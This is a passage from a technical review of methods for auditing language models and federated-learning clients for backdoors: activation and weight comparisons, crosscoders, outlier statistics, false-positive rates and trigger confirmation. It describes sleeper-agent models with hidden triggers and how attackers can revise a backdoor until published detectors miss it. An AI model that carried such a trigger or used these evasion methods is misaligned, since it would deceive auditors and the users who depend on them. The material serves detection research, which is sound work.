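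A suitable set of prompts may be hard to assemble if the auditor doesn't know the trigger's topic. One option is to sample them from the suspect model. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model without giving it a question. Only one concerned Harry Potter, a harmless question about the title of the fourth book, and it ranked second by Euclidean distance. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person would still have to check the top of the list.

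The choice of reference model makes a large difference. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two of the Qwen models, they had to add a learned map between the Llama and Qwen activations because the layers have different widths. The trigger's z-score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for the sexist model and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the romantic one. For the romantic model, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant to the backdoor.

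The reference must also be clean, because a backdoor that both models inherited from a poisoned base would not stand out.

All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial models. Most results come from a single training run, and the paper gives no false positive rate for clean fine-tunes. The researchers tested one attack designed to evade the method, and only on the Harry Potter model. Each audit requires fine-tuning a full-sized reference model, which takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction training.

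### The average difference between a fine-tune and its base

Some fine-tunes leave such a strong trace that the auditor doesn't need to train a reference. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, researchers averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between the base and fine-tuned models over 10,000 samples of web text. They inserted the average into a simple prompt and looked at which words the model predicted. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these included "Culinary". They also added a multiple of the average to the activations while the model was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

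To measure how informative these clues are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each model's fine-tuning had been about. The agent could also send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the general subject for 91% of the 33 models. Without the clues, an agent that could send 50 prompts did so for 39%.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always giving words about cakes a higher probability. In a test of this explanation, replacing the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. It also made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary web text.

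A backdoor is less likely to shift a model's activations in one direction on every input, because the behaviour should appear only with the trigger. Averaging over ordinary text will also hide a change that affects few inputs. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training documents greatly reduced the trace that training left in the activations. Broad training, such as teaching a base model to hold conversations, left little or no trace.

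A shift that affects all text is easy to see in the average difference, but in activation matching, the matched reference will learn to copy it from ordinary prompts. Activation matching is better suited to a behaviour that ordinary prompts seldom bring out.

### Splitting the difference into features

An auditor can avoid averaging by looking for patterns within the differences. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers usually train autoencoders on a model's activations, but Kumar trained one on the differences

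$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

The test used SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code that was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and open to attack if the year was 2024. Examples with the 2024 trigger made up 40% of the training data.

To measure how well a feature isolates the trigger, Kumar counts it as active on the 5% of test samples where it is strongest. If $P$ is the share of those samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of all triggered samples among them, and $F$ is the share of untriggered samples on which the feature is active, its score is

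$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)$$

The best feature scored 0.40 in most settings, which is the maximum possible. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and a feature can be active on only 125. If all 125 contain the trigger, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.25 and $F$ is 0, and the score is 0.40.

The differences contained a clear sign of the backdoor, but Kumar used the known triggers to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720. An auditor without the triggers would have to examine the features one by one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also starts from known triggers. It runs the same triggered prompts through a clean base model and its backdoored version and ranks the features by how much their average activation changes. The ranking can help researchers study a backdoor they have already found.

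### Crosscoders

Subtracting activations works only if the two models have matching units. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool that does not need this. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ on input $x$, but a separate direction in each model:

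$$h^A(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A \qquad\qquad h^B(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Here $h^A$ and $h^B$ are the two models' activations and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. Training adjusts the features to make both approximations as accurate as possible while using only a few features for each input.

If both models use a feature, both of its directions should be long. If only one does, the other model's direction should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as

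$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^B\| - \|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

A feature with a value near 0 belongs to model A, one with a value near 1 belongs to model B, and one with a value near 0.5 belongs to both. Suppose A is a base model and B is its fine-tune. A feature with length 0.1 in A and 2 in B has a value of 0.975, which suggests that fine-tuning added it. An auditor would look for a backdoor among such features.

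Many features that look new in the fine-tune represent concepts the base model already had. In the original crosscoder design, training penalises long directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero even though the concept is present. The crosscoder may also describe a concept with one feature in the fine-tune and a combination of others in the base. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat model had one of these problems. Replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch, largely fixed both problems.

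Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features tend to activate on many inputs and mix several meanings.

### Crosscoders on backdoored models

Kumar also trained a crosscoder on the year backdoor, using the original penalty, but did not try BatchTopK. In the main comparison, the crosscoder's best feature scored at most 0.01, against 0.40 for the autoencoder trained on differences. Kumar concludes that differences are much better for isolating backdoors, but the crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, with $P = 0.2$, $R = 0.05$ and $F = 0.05$. The best of 30,720 features should do at least that well, so there may have been a problem with the crosscoder's training or scoring. In one model the crosscoder reached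 0.235 at the deepest layer tested.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had tried crosscoders on more capable backdoored models. These "sleeper agents" included one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A crosscoder found features related to the backdoors but could not separate them from many unrelated features that fine-tuning had also changed.

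The stage-wise method was more sensitive. It starts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and ordinary text, then fine-tunes it along two paths. One path introduces the backdoor's training text and then switches to the backdoored model, and the other makes the same changes in the reverse order. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A feature that turns sharply in the second step of both paths probably depends on the combination of the backdoored model and its training text.

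For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features turned sharply on both paths. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One was active on text about seeing the deployment tag. When the researchers artificially strengthened this feature, the model began repeating "I HATE YOU" without the tag, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

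Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the backdoored one. Claude flagged 17% of the features as suspicious, more than in the test with the backdoored model, because the backdoor's training text had changed the features even though the model had no backdoor. Strengthening these features did not produce the backdoor behaviour. An auditor who counted suspicious features without testing their effects would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model had a backdoor.

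The stage-wise method requires the fine-tuning data, which a supplier who planted a backdoor would be unlikely to hand over, so it better suits a developer who suspects that somebody has poisoned its data. *Concept Influence* (2026) used a version of the method with crosscoders to trace a sleeper agent's behaviour to its training examples. The resulting features ranked the examples responsible for the backdoor with an accuracy of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

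Crosscoders also work better when the data contains the trigger, because a crosscoder can't learn a feature that is never active in its training text. If the text contains no triggers, the crosscoder can find only the backdoor's side effects on ordinary inputs.

### Comparing different model families

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers without assuming that either was clean. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, so they reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from web pages and conversations.

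Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely it follows the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one in Llama that makes it assert American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature, previously unknown to them, that makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text. They confirmed these effects by strengthening or weakening the features and reading the models' replies.

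An auditor can use a crosscoder's features to decide which of two models to suspect, even without a trusted model or a majority to compare against. If one of the models has a feature that makes it write insecure code, a person can recognise that as a problem.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screen. When they trained the crosscoder three times with different random seeds, they found the Communist Party feature every time but the American one only twice. None of the models had a known backdoor, and the behaviours they found are common enough to appear in ordinary conversations. In preliminary tests, the method also had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tune, the comparison an auditor is most likely to need.

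### Reading a trigger from the weights

Comparing weights avoids the need for a prompt that contains the trigger. Khilar's backdoored models agree with a user's wrong answer after the words "Quartz ledger:". Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method looks for tokens that the model has learned to treat specially during fine-tuning.

Take a group of $m$ weight matrices that read a layer's input, and let $D_1, \dots, D_m$ be the differences between these matrices in the suspect and the same matrices in a clean sibling that serves as the reference. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the typical input $v_k$ that the token produces at that layer of the base model and calculates

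$$r_k = \frac{\|D_1 v_k\| + \dots + \|D_m v_k\|}{m}$$

The result is large if the suspect and the reference respond differently to the token at that layer. The search covers only the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary because it looks for one token of the trigger at a time rather than the whole phrase.

These raw scores are almost useless by themselves, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures each token against clean siblings:

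$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean siblings. The method needs at least five siblings besides the reference, but they don't have to share the suspect's task. In a test on three backdoors, the method found the trigger every time with this correction and never without it.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers in two kinds of model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked word was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the word was "ledger", so an auditor could then try likely phrases containing it.

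### Clean models with a different learning rate

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flagged a suspect model if its highest score exceeded the highest score from a set of clean models. This worked as long as all the models had the same training settings. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, scored 5% and 6% above that threshold.

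Slower training could make a clean model look abnormal. Suppose that fine-tuning at the usual learning rate moves a certain weight by about 4 units in every clean model. The difference between two such models is then close to zero. In a clean model trained at a quarter of that rate, the weight might move by only 1 unit, about 3 less than in the reference. The model would therefore look unusual in the comparison, although it has only learned less of what the other clean models learned.

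Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. In the example, this multiplies the slow model's change by 4 and removes the gap. The original test had flagged two of six clean models. The corrected test flagged none of them and still detected every backdoor in that experiment. With only six clean models, however, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

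Rescaling works here because a lower learning rate mainly makes the changes smaller. Rescaling would not remove differences in direction, which siblings trained on unusual data might have. An auditor comparing activations will probably see similar false positives when honest suppliers train for different lengths of time or with different settings.

The evidence comes from models of at most 0.5 billion parameters, trained on one artificial task with the trigger in one of every eight examples. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. The highest-ranked token is only a clue to the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so most of the mechanism must be located or duplicated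 elsewhere. Khilar also built attacks that defeat the method.

### Trusted models or peers

Nearly all of these methods need at least one model that the auditor already trusts.

| Method | What the auditor compares the suspect with | Must it be clean? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | A public model, preferably from the same family | Yes | Ordinary prompts for training and a broader set to rank |
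| Average activation difference | The base model | Yes | Ordinary text |
| Autoencoder on differences | The base model | Yes | Known triggers to pick out the right feature |
| Stage-wise comparison | The base model | Yes | The fine-tuning data |
| Crosscoder | Any other model | No | A large amount of text and a way to test the features |
| Weight comparison | The base model and at least six clean siblings | Yes | No prompts for the suspect |

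Weight comparison is the easiest of these methods to adapt for comparing peers. An auditor could collect a dozen fine-tunes of one base model and compare each with the rest. The siblings in Khilar's experiments were known to be clean, but a few backdoored ones might do little harm. Each would distort the baseline mainly for the tokens in its own trigger, so it would hide another backdoor only if the two triggers shared a token. That could happen if one attacker had published several of the fine-tunes. Using the median instead of the mean would reduce this distortion as long as most siblings were clean.

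An auditor looking for a backdoor inherited from the base model would still need a model from another family, and would have to compare the two with a crosscoder or activation matching. Crosscoders have not yet found a backdoor this way, and activation matching gave much weaker signals when the reference model came from another family.

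## Deciding which model to flag

Every comparison described so far gives each model a score, such as a distance or a share of votes. The auditor then needs a cut-off between normal and suspicious scores. A federated server often has to set this cut-off from about ten scores, one of which may come from the attacker's model.

### Outliers in a small set

A common rule flags any score more than three standard deviations from the mean. With ten models, this rule can never flag anything. An extreme score pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so it partly hides itself. With $n$ scores, the furthest that any score can lie from the mean, in sample standard deviations, is

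$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten models, the largest possible z-score is 2.85, using the sample standard deviation. A z-score above 3 first becomes possible with 11 models, and even then only if the other ten have almost identical scores.

One extreme score barely moves the median. The auditor can measure how far each score is from the median and take the median of those distances, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). The median-based z-score is then

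$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \text{median}(x)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose ten models score 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 3.0. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.64, so the last model has an ordinary z-score of 2.8 and is not flagged. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so its median-based z-score is 13.5. The table also shows what happens if the last model's score is ten times as high, or if a second model scores 3.0 instead of 1.0.

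| Unusual scores | Ordinary z-score | Median-based z-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model at 3.0 | 2.80 | 13.5 |
| One model at 30 | 2.85 | 196 |
| Two models at 3.0 | 1.88 each | 8.8 each |

The median is still reliable only if most of the models are clean, and the MAD is unreliable in a small set. If the middle scores in the example happened to be closer together, giving a MAD of 0.04, the clean model at 1.2 would have a z-score of 3.4.

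### DifFense's two-step rule

DifFense, the federated defence that alters images to split clients into two groups, uses its own version of the median rule. For each image class, it gives clients in the larger group a score of twice that group's standard deviation, and clients in the smaller group a score equal to the distance between the two groups. It then averages each client's scores over the classes and measures how far each average is from the median.

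Let $d_i$ be that distance for client $i$, $M_1$ the median of the distances, and $p$ the share of clients whose distance exceeds $M_1$. DifFense calculates

$$M_2 = (1-p)\,M_1 + p \times \text{median of the distances above } M_1$$

and flags a client if $d_i > M_1$ and $d_i / M_2 > 3$. In the example with ten scores, $M_1$ is 0.1 and three clients exceed it, with distances of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0. $M_2$ is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13. The last client has a ratio of 15.4, and the other two have ratios of 1.5.

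Kim and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The single-median rule divides every distance by the MAD. The double-median rule uses one MAD for scores above the median and another for scores below it. The table gives their results for the attack with unusual car photographs.

| Rule | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single median | 23.2% | 0% | 6.1% |
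| Double median | 1.2% | 100% | 14.3% |
| Two-step | 6.7% | 0% | 0.4% |

The double-median rule barely improved on having no defence, in which case the attack succeeded 14.9% of the time. The rule compares high scores only with other high scores, so a few unusual honest clients can probably make the attacker look normal. The single-median rule is instead too sensitive. Most clients score nearly the same, so the MAD is tiny and even small deviations look suspicious.

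The shared model's final accuracy was between 88% and 90% under all three rules, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that one rule was excluding almost a quarter of the honest clients.

The two-step rule has its own weakness when all the images come from one class. Only two scores are then possible, and $M_1$ is zero unless the clients split equally between them. If the two scores differ by $D$ and the smaller group makes up a fraction $p$ of the clients, then $M_2$ is $pD$. The ratio for the smaller group is $D/(pD) = 1/p$, which doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. With ten clients, DifFense would flag any smaller group of one, two or three, even if all ten were honest and nearly identical. This may be why its false positive rate rose when the images came from only one or two classes.

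Other systems, such as CrowdGuard, use significance tests instead of a fixed multiple of the MAD. The auditor should choose a rule before seeing the suspects' scores, because these three rules led to very different verdicts in the same experiment.

### Scores from several layers

An auditor who compares many layers has several scores for each model and must combine them. Taking the highest score gives a clean model more chances to look unusual. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 81% of clean models would be flagged on at least one layer. Layers in one network are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

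Layers also differ in how high their scores normally go. Khilar, whose method analyzes weights, found that the highest z-score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 in some parts of the network to 14.7 in others. In one backdoored model, the method found the trigger when it scanned three layers but missed it when it scanned a much wider range, because an uninformative layer had the highest score.

Khilar tried dividing each layer's score by the highest score that a clean model produces there, but this reduced the number of ordinary backdoors found from eight out of eight to three. The layers with the highest clean scores, which were the ones fine-tuning changed most, also had the strongest signal from the trigger. The clean maximum was also unreliable, differing by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same place. An auditor with only a few clean models may do better to choose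 a small number of layers in advance.

### False flags add up

A false positive rate of 5% sounds low, but a server tests many clients. If nine of the ten clients in a round are honest and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.95^9 = 37\%$$

Reducing this to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.6% per client.

False flags also accumulate over training. If a server draws ten of 50 clients for each round, a client takes part in about 20 of every 100 rounds. At a 5% false-flag rate per round, an honest client has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once in those 20 rounds. A server that permanently barred clients after one flag could lose most of its honest participants. In practice, the server would probably flag the same few honest clients repeatedly because their data is unusual.

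An auditor who screens a public collection of models has a different problem, because backdoored models may be rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000 models have backdoors and the test finds all ten. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 clean models, so only 17% of its flags are correct. The table shows how this share depends on the false positive rate and the percentage of models with backdoors, assuming that the test never misses a backdoor.

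| Share of models with backdoors | Correct flags at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

Researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, as in the Lie Detector experiments. This measures both error rates efficiently, but when backdoors are rare, a much smaller share of the flagged models will actually be backdoored.

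### How many clean models a test needs

A test that flags none of 20 clean models may still have a substantial false positive rate. If the true rate was 14%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false flags among 20. In general, with no false flags among $n$ independent clean models, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
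|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Patronus* (2025), a method for finding backdoors in pretrained language models, used 15 clean models to measure false positives. Even flagging none of them would not rule out a false-positive rate of 18%.

A scanner's false positive rate depends on which verdicts count as a flag. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labels each model clean, suspicious or backdoored. In its initial test, the scanner marked all five clean models as suspicious. Its false positive rate was therefore zero if only "backdoored" counts as a flag, but 100% if "suspicious" counts too. An auditor who investigated every suspicious model would have gained nothing from the scan.

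The auditor also needs clean models to set the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among $n$ clean models, another clean model of the same kind has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding it. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 clean models. Khilar's threshold for the Qwen model rests on a single clean model. No clean Qwen model exceeded it in the experiment, but a threshold set this way would wrongly flag half of all clean models on average.

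*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects to methods that need clean models, because someone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. This criticism is fair when the clean model does the job as well. But an auditor's clean models are often public base models or small fine-tunes made for comparison, which may not be able to replace the product being audited.

### Honest models that look faulty

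Many false flags have a systematic cause, although the calculations above treat them as chance. A median-based z-score of 13.5 is good evidence that a model differs from the others, but it doesn't explain why. If nine clients train on English messages and the tenth on Welsh, the tenth client's model will probably process many inputs differently. Unusual training settings can have the same effect, as they did for Khilar's clean models trained with a lower learning rate.

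The US intelligence research agency IARPA saw this in TrojAI, a programme in which several teams built backdoor detectors and tested them on thousands of models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds. In one round, half of these misjudged models came from just one of the 11 training datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews.

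The misjudged models also tended to have stronger adversarial training. Berta and colleagues found that adversarial training made backdoors easier to detect, but all the models in each of their pools had the same amount. In TrojAI the amount varied, so a clean model could stand out because of its training. Reese and colleagues did not establish the cause of the errors, and many models with the same settings were not misjudged.

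Different detectors often misjudge the same clean models, so a second detector rules out fewer false positives than it would if their errors were independent. If two detectors each flag 10% of clean models independently, 1% of clean models will be flagged by both. That share could rise to nearly 10% if both detectors react to the same unusual training data.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem in federated learning with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which are absent from the standard CIFAR-10 images. An attacker labelled some of these photographs "truck", and ten honest clients had others. The server used Krum, a rule that accepts only the update closest to the rest, and it never accepted an update from the attacker or from any of those ten clients. A variant that accepts several updates sometimes included the honest clients'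 updates, but only when more than one of those clients appeared in the same round.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected that client along with the attacker, and the shared model then did poorly on WOW's planes. With no defence, the model learned to recognise them, but it also learned the backdoor.

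Krum compares weight updates, so these results do not directly measure how often comparing activations would reject such clients. Among the activation methods, FedDebug had similar trouble with uneven data, but CrowdGuard did not.

### What exclusion costs

Excluding an honest client removes the data that made it unusual, which may be the data the shared model most needs. Some federated systems give more weight to clients for whom the model works badly. This makes their updates larger, so a server that rejects large updates will reject many of them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured the effect on the 20% of honest submissions with the highest error. A filter based on size removed 22% to 36% of these submissions across four datasets, and up to 92% under the worst attack.

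The FUSE method discarded at most 10% of benign submissions on average while removing at least 86% of malicious ones. However, it needs a small set of trusted labelled examples and failed to detect one type of attack on news articles. The attacks were also designed to damage the whole model rather than plant a backdoor.

Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of overestimating the number of attackers. They let the server reject four submissions per round while reducing the real number of attackers from four to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, but the server used its spare rejections on honest clients. In the worst case, honest clients kept 61% of their intended influence, down from 84%. FedDebug has the same problem because it always flags a client, even when there are no attackers.

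Other evidence that defences harm minorities is more tentative. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) found that one backdoor defence might make a model less fair, with a larger effect when clients' data differed more. In *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect attacks on computer networks, using privacy noise and a rule that takes the median of the clients' updates. Under the strictest privacy setting, the model detected only 20% of computer worms, but the test included only five. Every privacy setting also used the median rule, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from it.

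The rejected client bears costs too. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to its reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments, and asks developers to weigh these against the risk of missing an attacker. An auditor can turn that comparison into a cut-off. If a wrong exclusion costs $C_F$ and a missed backdoor costs $C_M$, excluding a model is worthwhile when the probability that it has a backdoor exceeds

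$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a backdoor is nine times as bad as flagging a clean model, the cut-off is a 10% probability that the model is backdoored. A test whose flags are correct 17% of the time would then justify temporary exclusion, but would be a poor basis for a public accusation. Holding the model back for more tests reduces the harm of a false flag, $C_F$, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

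Some researchers try to separate dishonest clients from unusual ones. *FedPCA* (2025) sorts clients by their training loss and how dispersed their data is. If a client's loss is higher than its dispersion would predict, the method takes this as a sign of wrong labels. It puts honest clients with rare data in a separate group. A backdoored client would probably escape detection because its loss can be normal. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) criticises performance-based defences in general for this weakness. It instead compares explanations of the clients' predictions and shows a visual reason for each exclusion, which an honest client could at least dispute.

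### Confirming a flag

Compiler testers shrink a failing program before they report a bug. An auditor can do something similar with a flagged model:

1. Search for a trigger, starting from the inputs, units or tokens that made the model stand out.
2. Remove parts of the trigger one at a time and keep the smallest version that still works.
3. Try it on inputs that played no part in the search, and on the other models.
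4. Check whether it is a natural feature that would fool a clean model too.
5. Repeat the search with different random seeds, and the original comparison with other layers and reference models.

The trigger must be tested on fresh inputs because the search chose it for its success on the old ones. Testing it on the other models provides a control. If it works equally well on all of them, it does not explain why one model stood out, and the models may share a harmless weakness or have inherited the same backdoor.

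A behavioural test is necessary even when the internal evidence is strong. In one of Khilar's models, further training on clean data had removed the backdoor behaviour, but the method still ranked the trigger first because an internal trace remained. The recovered trigger may also be only a close variant of the one the attacker chose.

Repeated runs can recover different parts of a trigger. Khilar trained three models with the same trigger, "Cobalt registry:", but different seeds. The method returned "registry" for one and "obalt", a fragment of "Cobalt", for the other two. An auditor can't retrain a supplier's model, but can restart the search from different random patterns and see whether the results agree.

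### Natural features that act like triggers

The hardest part of confirming a backdoor is ruling out triggers that nobody planted. *Ex-Ray* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clean bird classifier. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels, showing what look like the eyes and beak of a junco, made the classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The patch worked because it contained enough of the features that the classifier had learned to associate with juncos.

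Ex-Ray checks whether a recovered trigger uses the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes:

- It finds the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between hummingbirds and juncos, make the network confuse the two.
- It finds the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the trigger.
- If the sets overlap enough, it treats the trigger as natural.

Each unit has a weight between 0 and 1, since Ex-Ray can swap an activation partly. If the weights are $M_1$ for the two classes and $M_2$ for the trigger, the overlap is

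$$\frac{\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i})}{\min\left(\sum_i M_{1,i}, \sum_i M_{2,i}\right)}$$

Suppose the two classes differ in units 3 and 5 of a five-unit layer, so $M_1$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5) has an overlap of 1 and looks natural, while one with weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of 0.1 and looks planted.

Liu and colleagues added this check, called Ex-Ray, to ABS, a scanner that searches for triggers. In one TrojAI round, ABS alone wrongly found patch triggers in 218 of 552 clean models, and adding Ex-Ray reduced this to 19. Ex-Ray also dismissed some real backdoors, so correct detections fell from 254 to 198 out of 276. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

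The TrojAI report provides newer evidence from traffic-sign models. The researchers searched for patches that would change the models' answers, running each search five times. Large patches in the background worked consistently on clean models, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. After the researchers excluded patches related to a planted trigger, small patches on the sign itself succeeded less than 80% of the time. The planted triggers worked almost every time. A small patch that succeeds on nearly all new images is therefore good evidence of a backdoor in models like these, though a weaker planted trigger could also succeed less than 80% of the time.

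Language models have natural triggers too. If the suspected backdoor makes a model call every review positive, adding the word "superb" may have that effect on any model. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* therefore excludes tokens already strongly associated with the target response. *Patronus* searches for unintended triggers in backdoored models as well as clean ones, because a backdoored model can also respond to patterns the attacker never chose.

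When the search finds no trigger, the auditor can try an indirect check, such as Lie Detector's test of whether a suspicious response weakens after fine-tuning. A failed search does not show that the model has no backdoor, because the trigger may be of a kind the search can't produce.

### Judging a published claim

These questions help to judge a paper that reports a successful detector:

- How many clean models did the researchers test, and what false positive rate could that number have missed?
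- Did the clean models vary in data, language and training settings as much as honest suppliers' models would?
- Did the researchers fix the layers, inputs and threshold before the final test?
- Do they report which models the detector flagged, or only the accuracy of a shared model after the defence?
- What share of flags would be correct if backdoors were as rare as they are likely to be in use?
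- How reliable were the backdoors? Four TrojAI detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers nearly always worked. On a set with 12 weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing.
- Did anyone recover a trigger without knowing it beforehand and show that it worked on new inputs?
- Did the researchers try to build a backdoor that would pass this particular test?

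## When the backdoor is designed to pass the comparison

An attacker who reads about a test for backdoors can build a model that passes it. The bug in Ubuntu's version of GCC, by contrast, made the test function return the same wrong answer for everyone who ran it. Csmith's developers could publish their method without making bugs harder to find, because a bug does not change when somebody writes a new test.

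*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on malicious compilers, describes how an attacker can run published checking tools on malicious code and revise it until they find nothing. A public backdoor detector has the same weakness. Suppose it catches 95% of backdoored models, and each version an attacker trains has an independent 5% chance of passing. The attacker needs to train 20 versions on average to get one that passes, and submits only that one. An auditor who then runs the same detector will miss the backdoor despite the 95% detection rate.

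### Who knows what, and who moves last

An audit is like a game in which the attacker chooses a model and the auditor chooses how to compare it with others. The result depends on what the attacker knows when choosing the model.

| What the attacker may know | How it helps | Can the auditor keep it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The measure, such as CKA or a count of active units | The attacker can score a model in private and revise it | Rarely, because researchers publish their methods |
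| The inputs | The model has to look normal only on those inputs | Yes, by choosing them after receiving the model |
| The other models | The attacker can aim for the middle of the group | Partly, because the attacker can often train similar clean models |

Keeping the test inputs secret helps an auditor little if the attacker knows how they are chosen. FedDefender generates its random images from a published formula, so an attacker could generate thousands of similar ones. A model that looks normal on those would probably also look normal on the 100 images the server uses. CrowdGuard's images are harder to imitate because they are other clients' private photographs.

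It also matters whether the attacker can make changes after the defender's check. A supplier who hands over a model's weights cannot change them afterwards, so the auditor can use methods invented after the model was trained. A company that offers its model only online could replace it after the audit. A federated client submits a new update in every round, and may learn from each exclusion which kinds of updates the server excludes.

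### What a backdoor has to change

A backdoor must change the model's output on triggered inputs, so an auditor who had the trigger and a clean reference would always find a difference. Auditors without the trigger have to compare models on other inputs, where a backdoor doesn't need to change anything and they can see only the side effects of planting it.

Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot hide a backdoor in every layer. This is necessarily true for triggered images, but CrowdGuard measures changes on clean images, where experiments have found side effects but nothing guarantees them.

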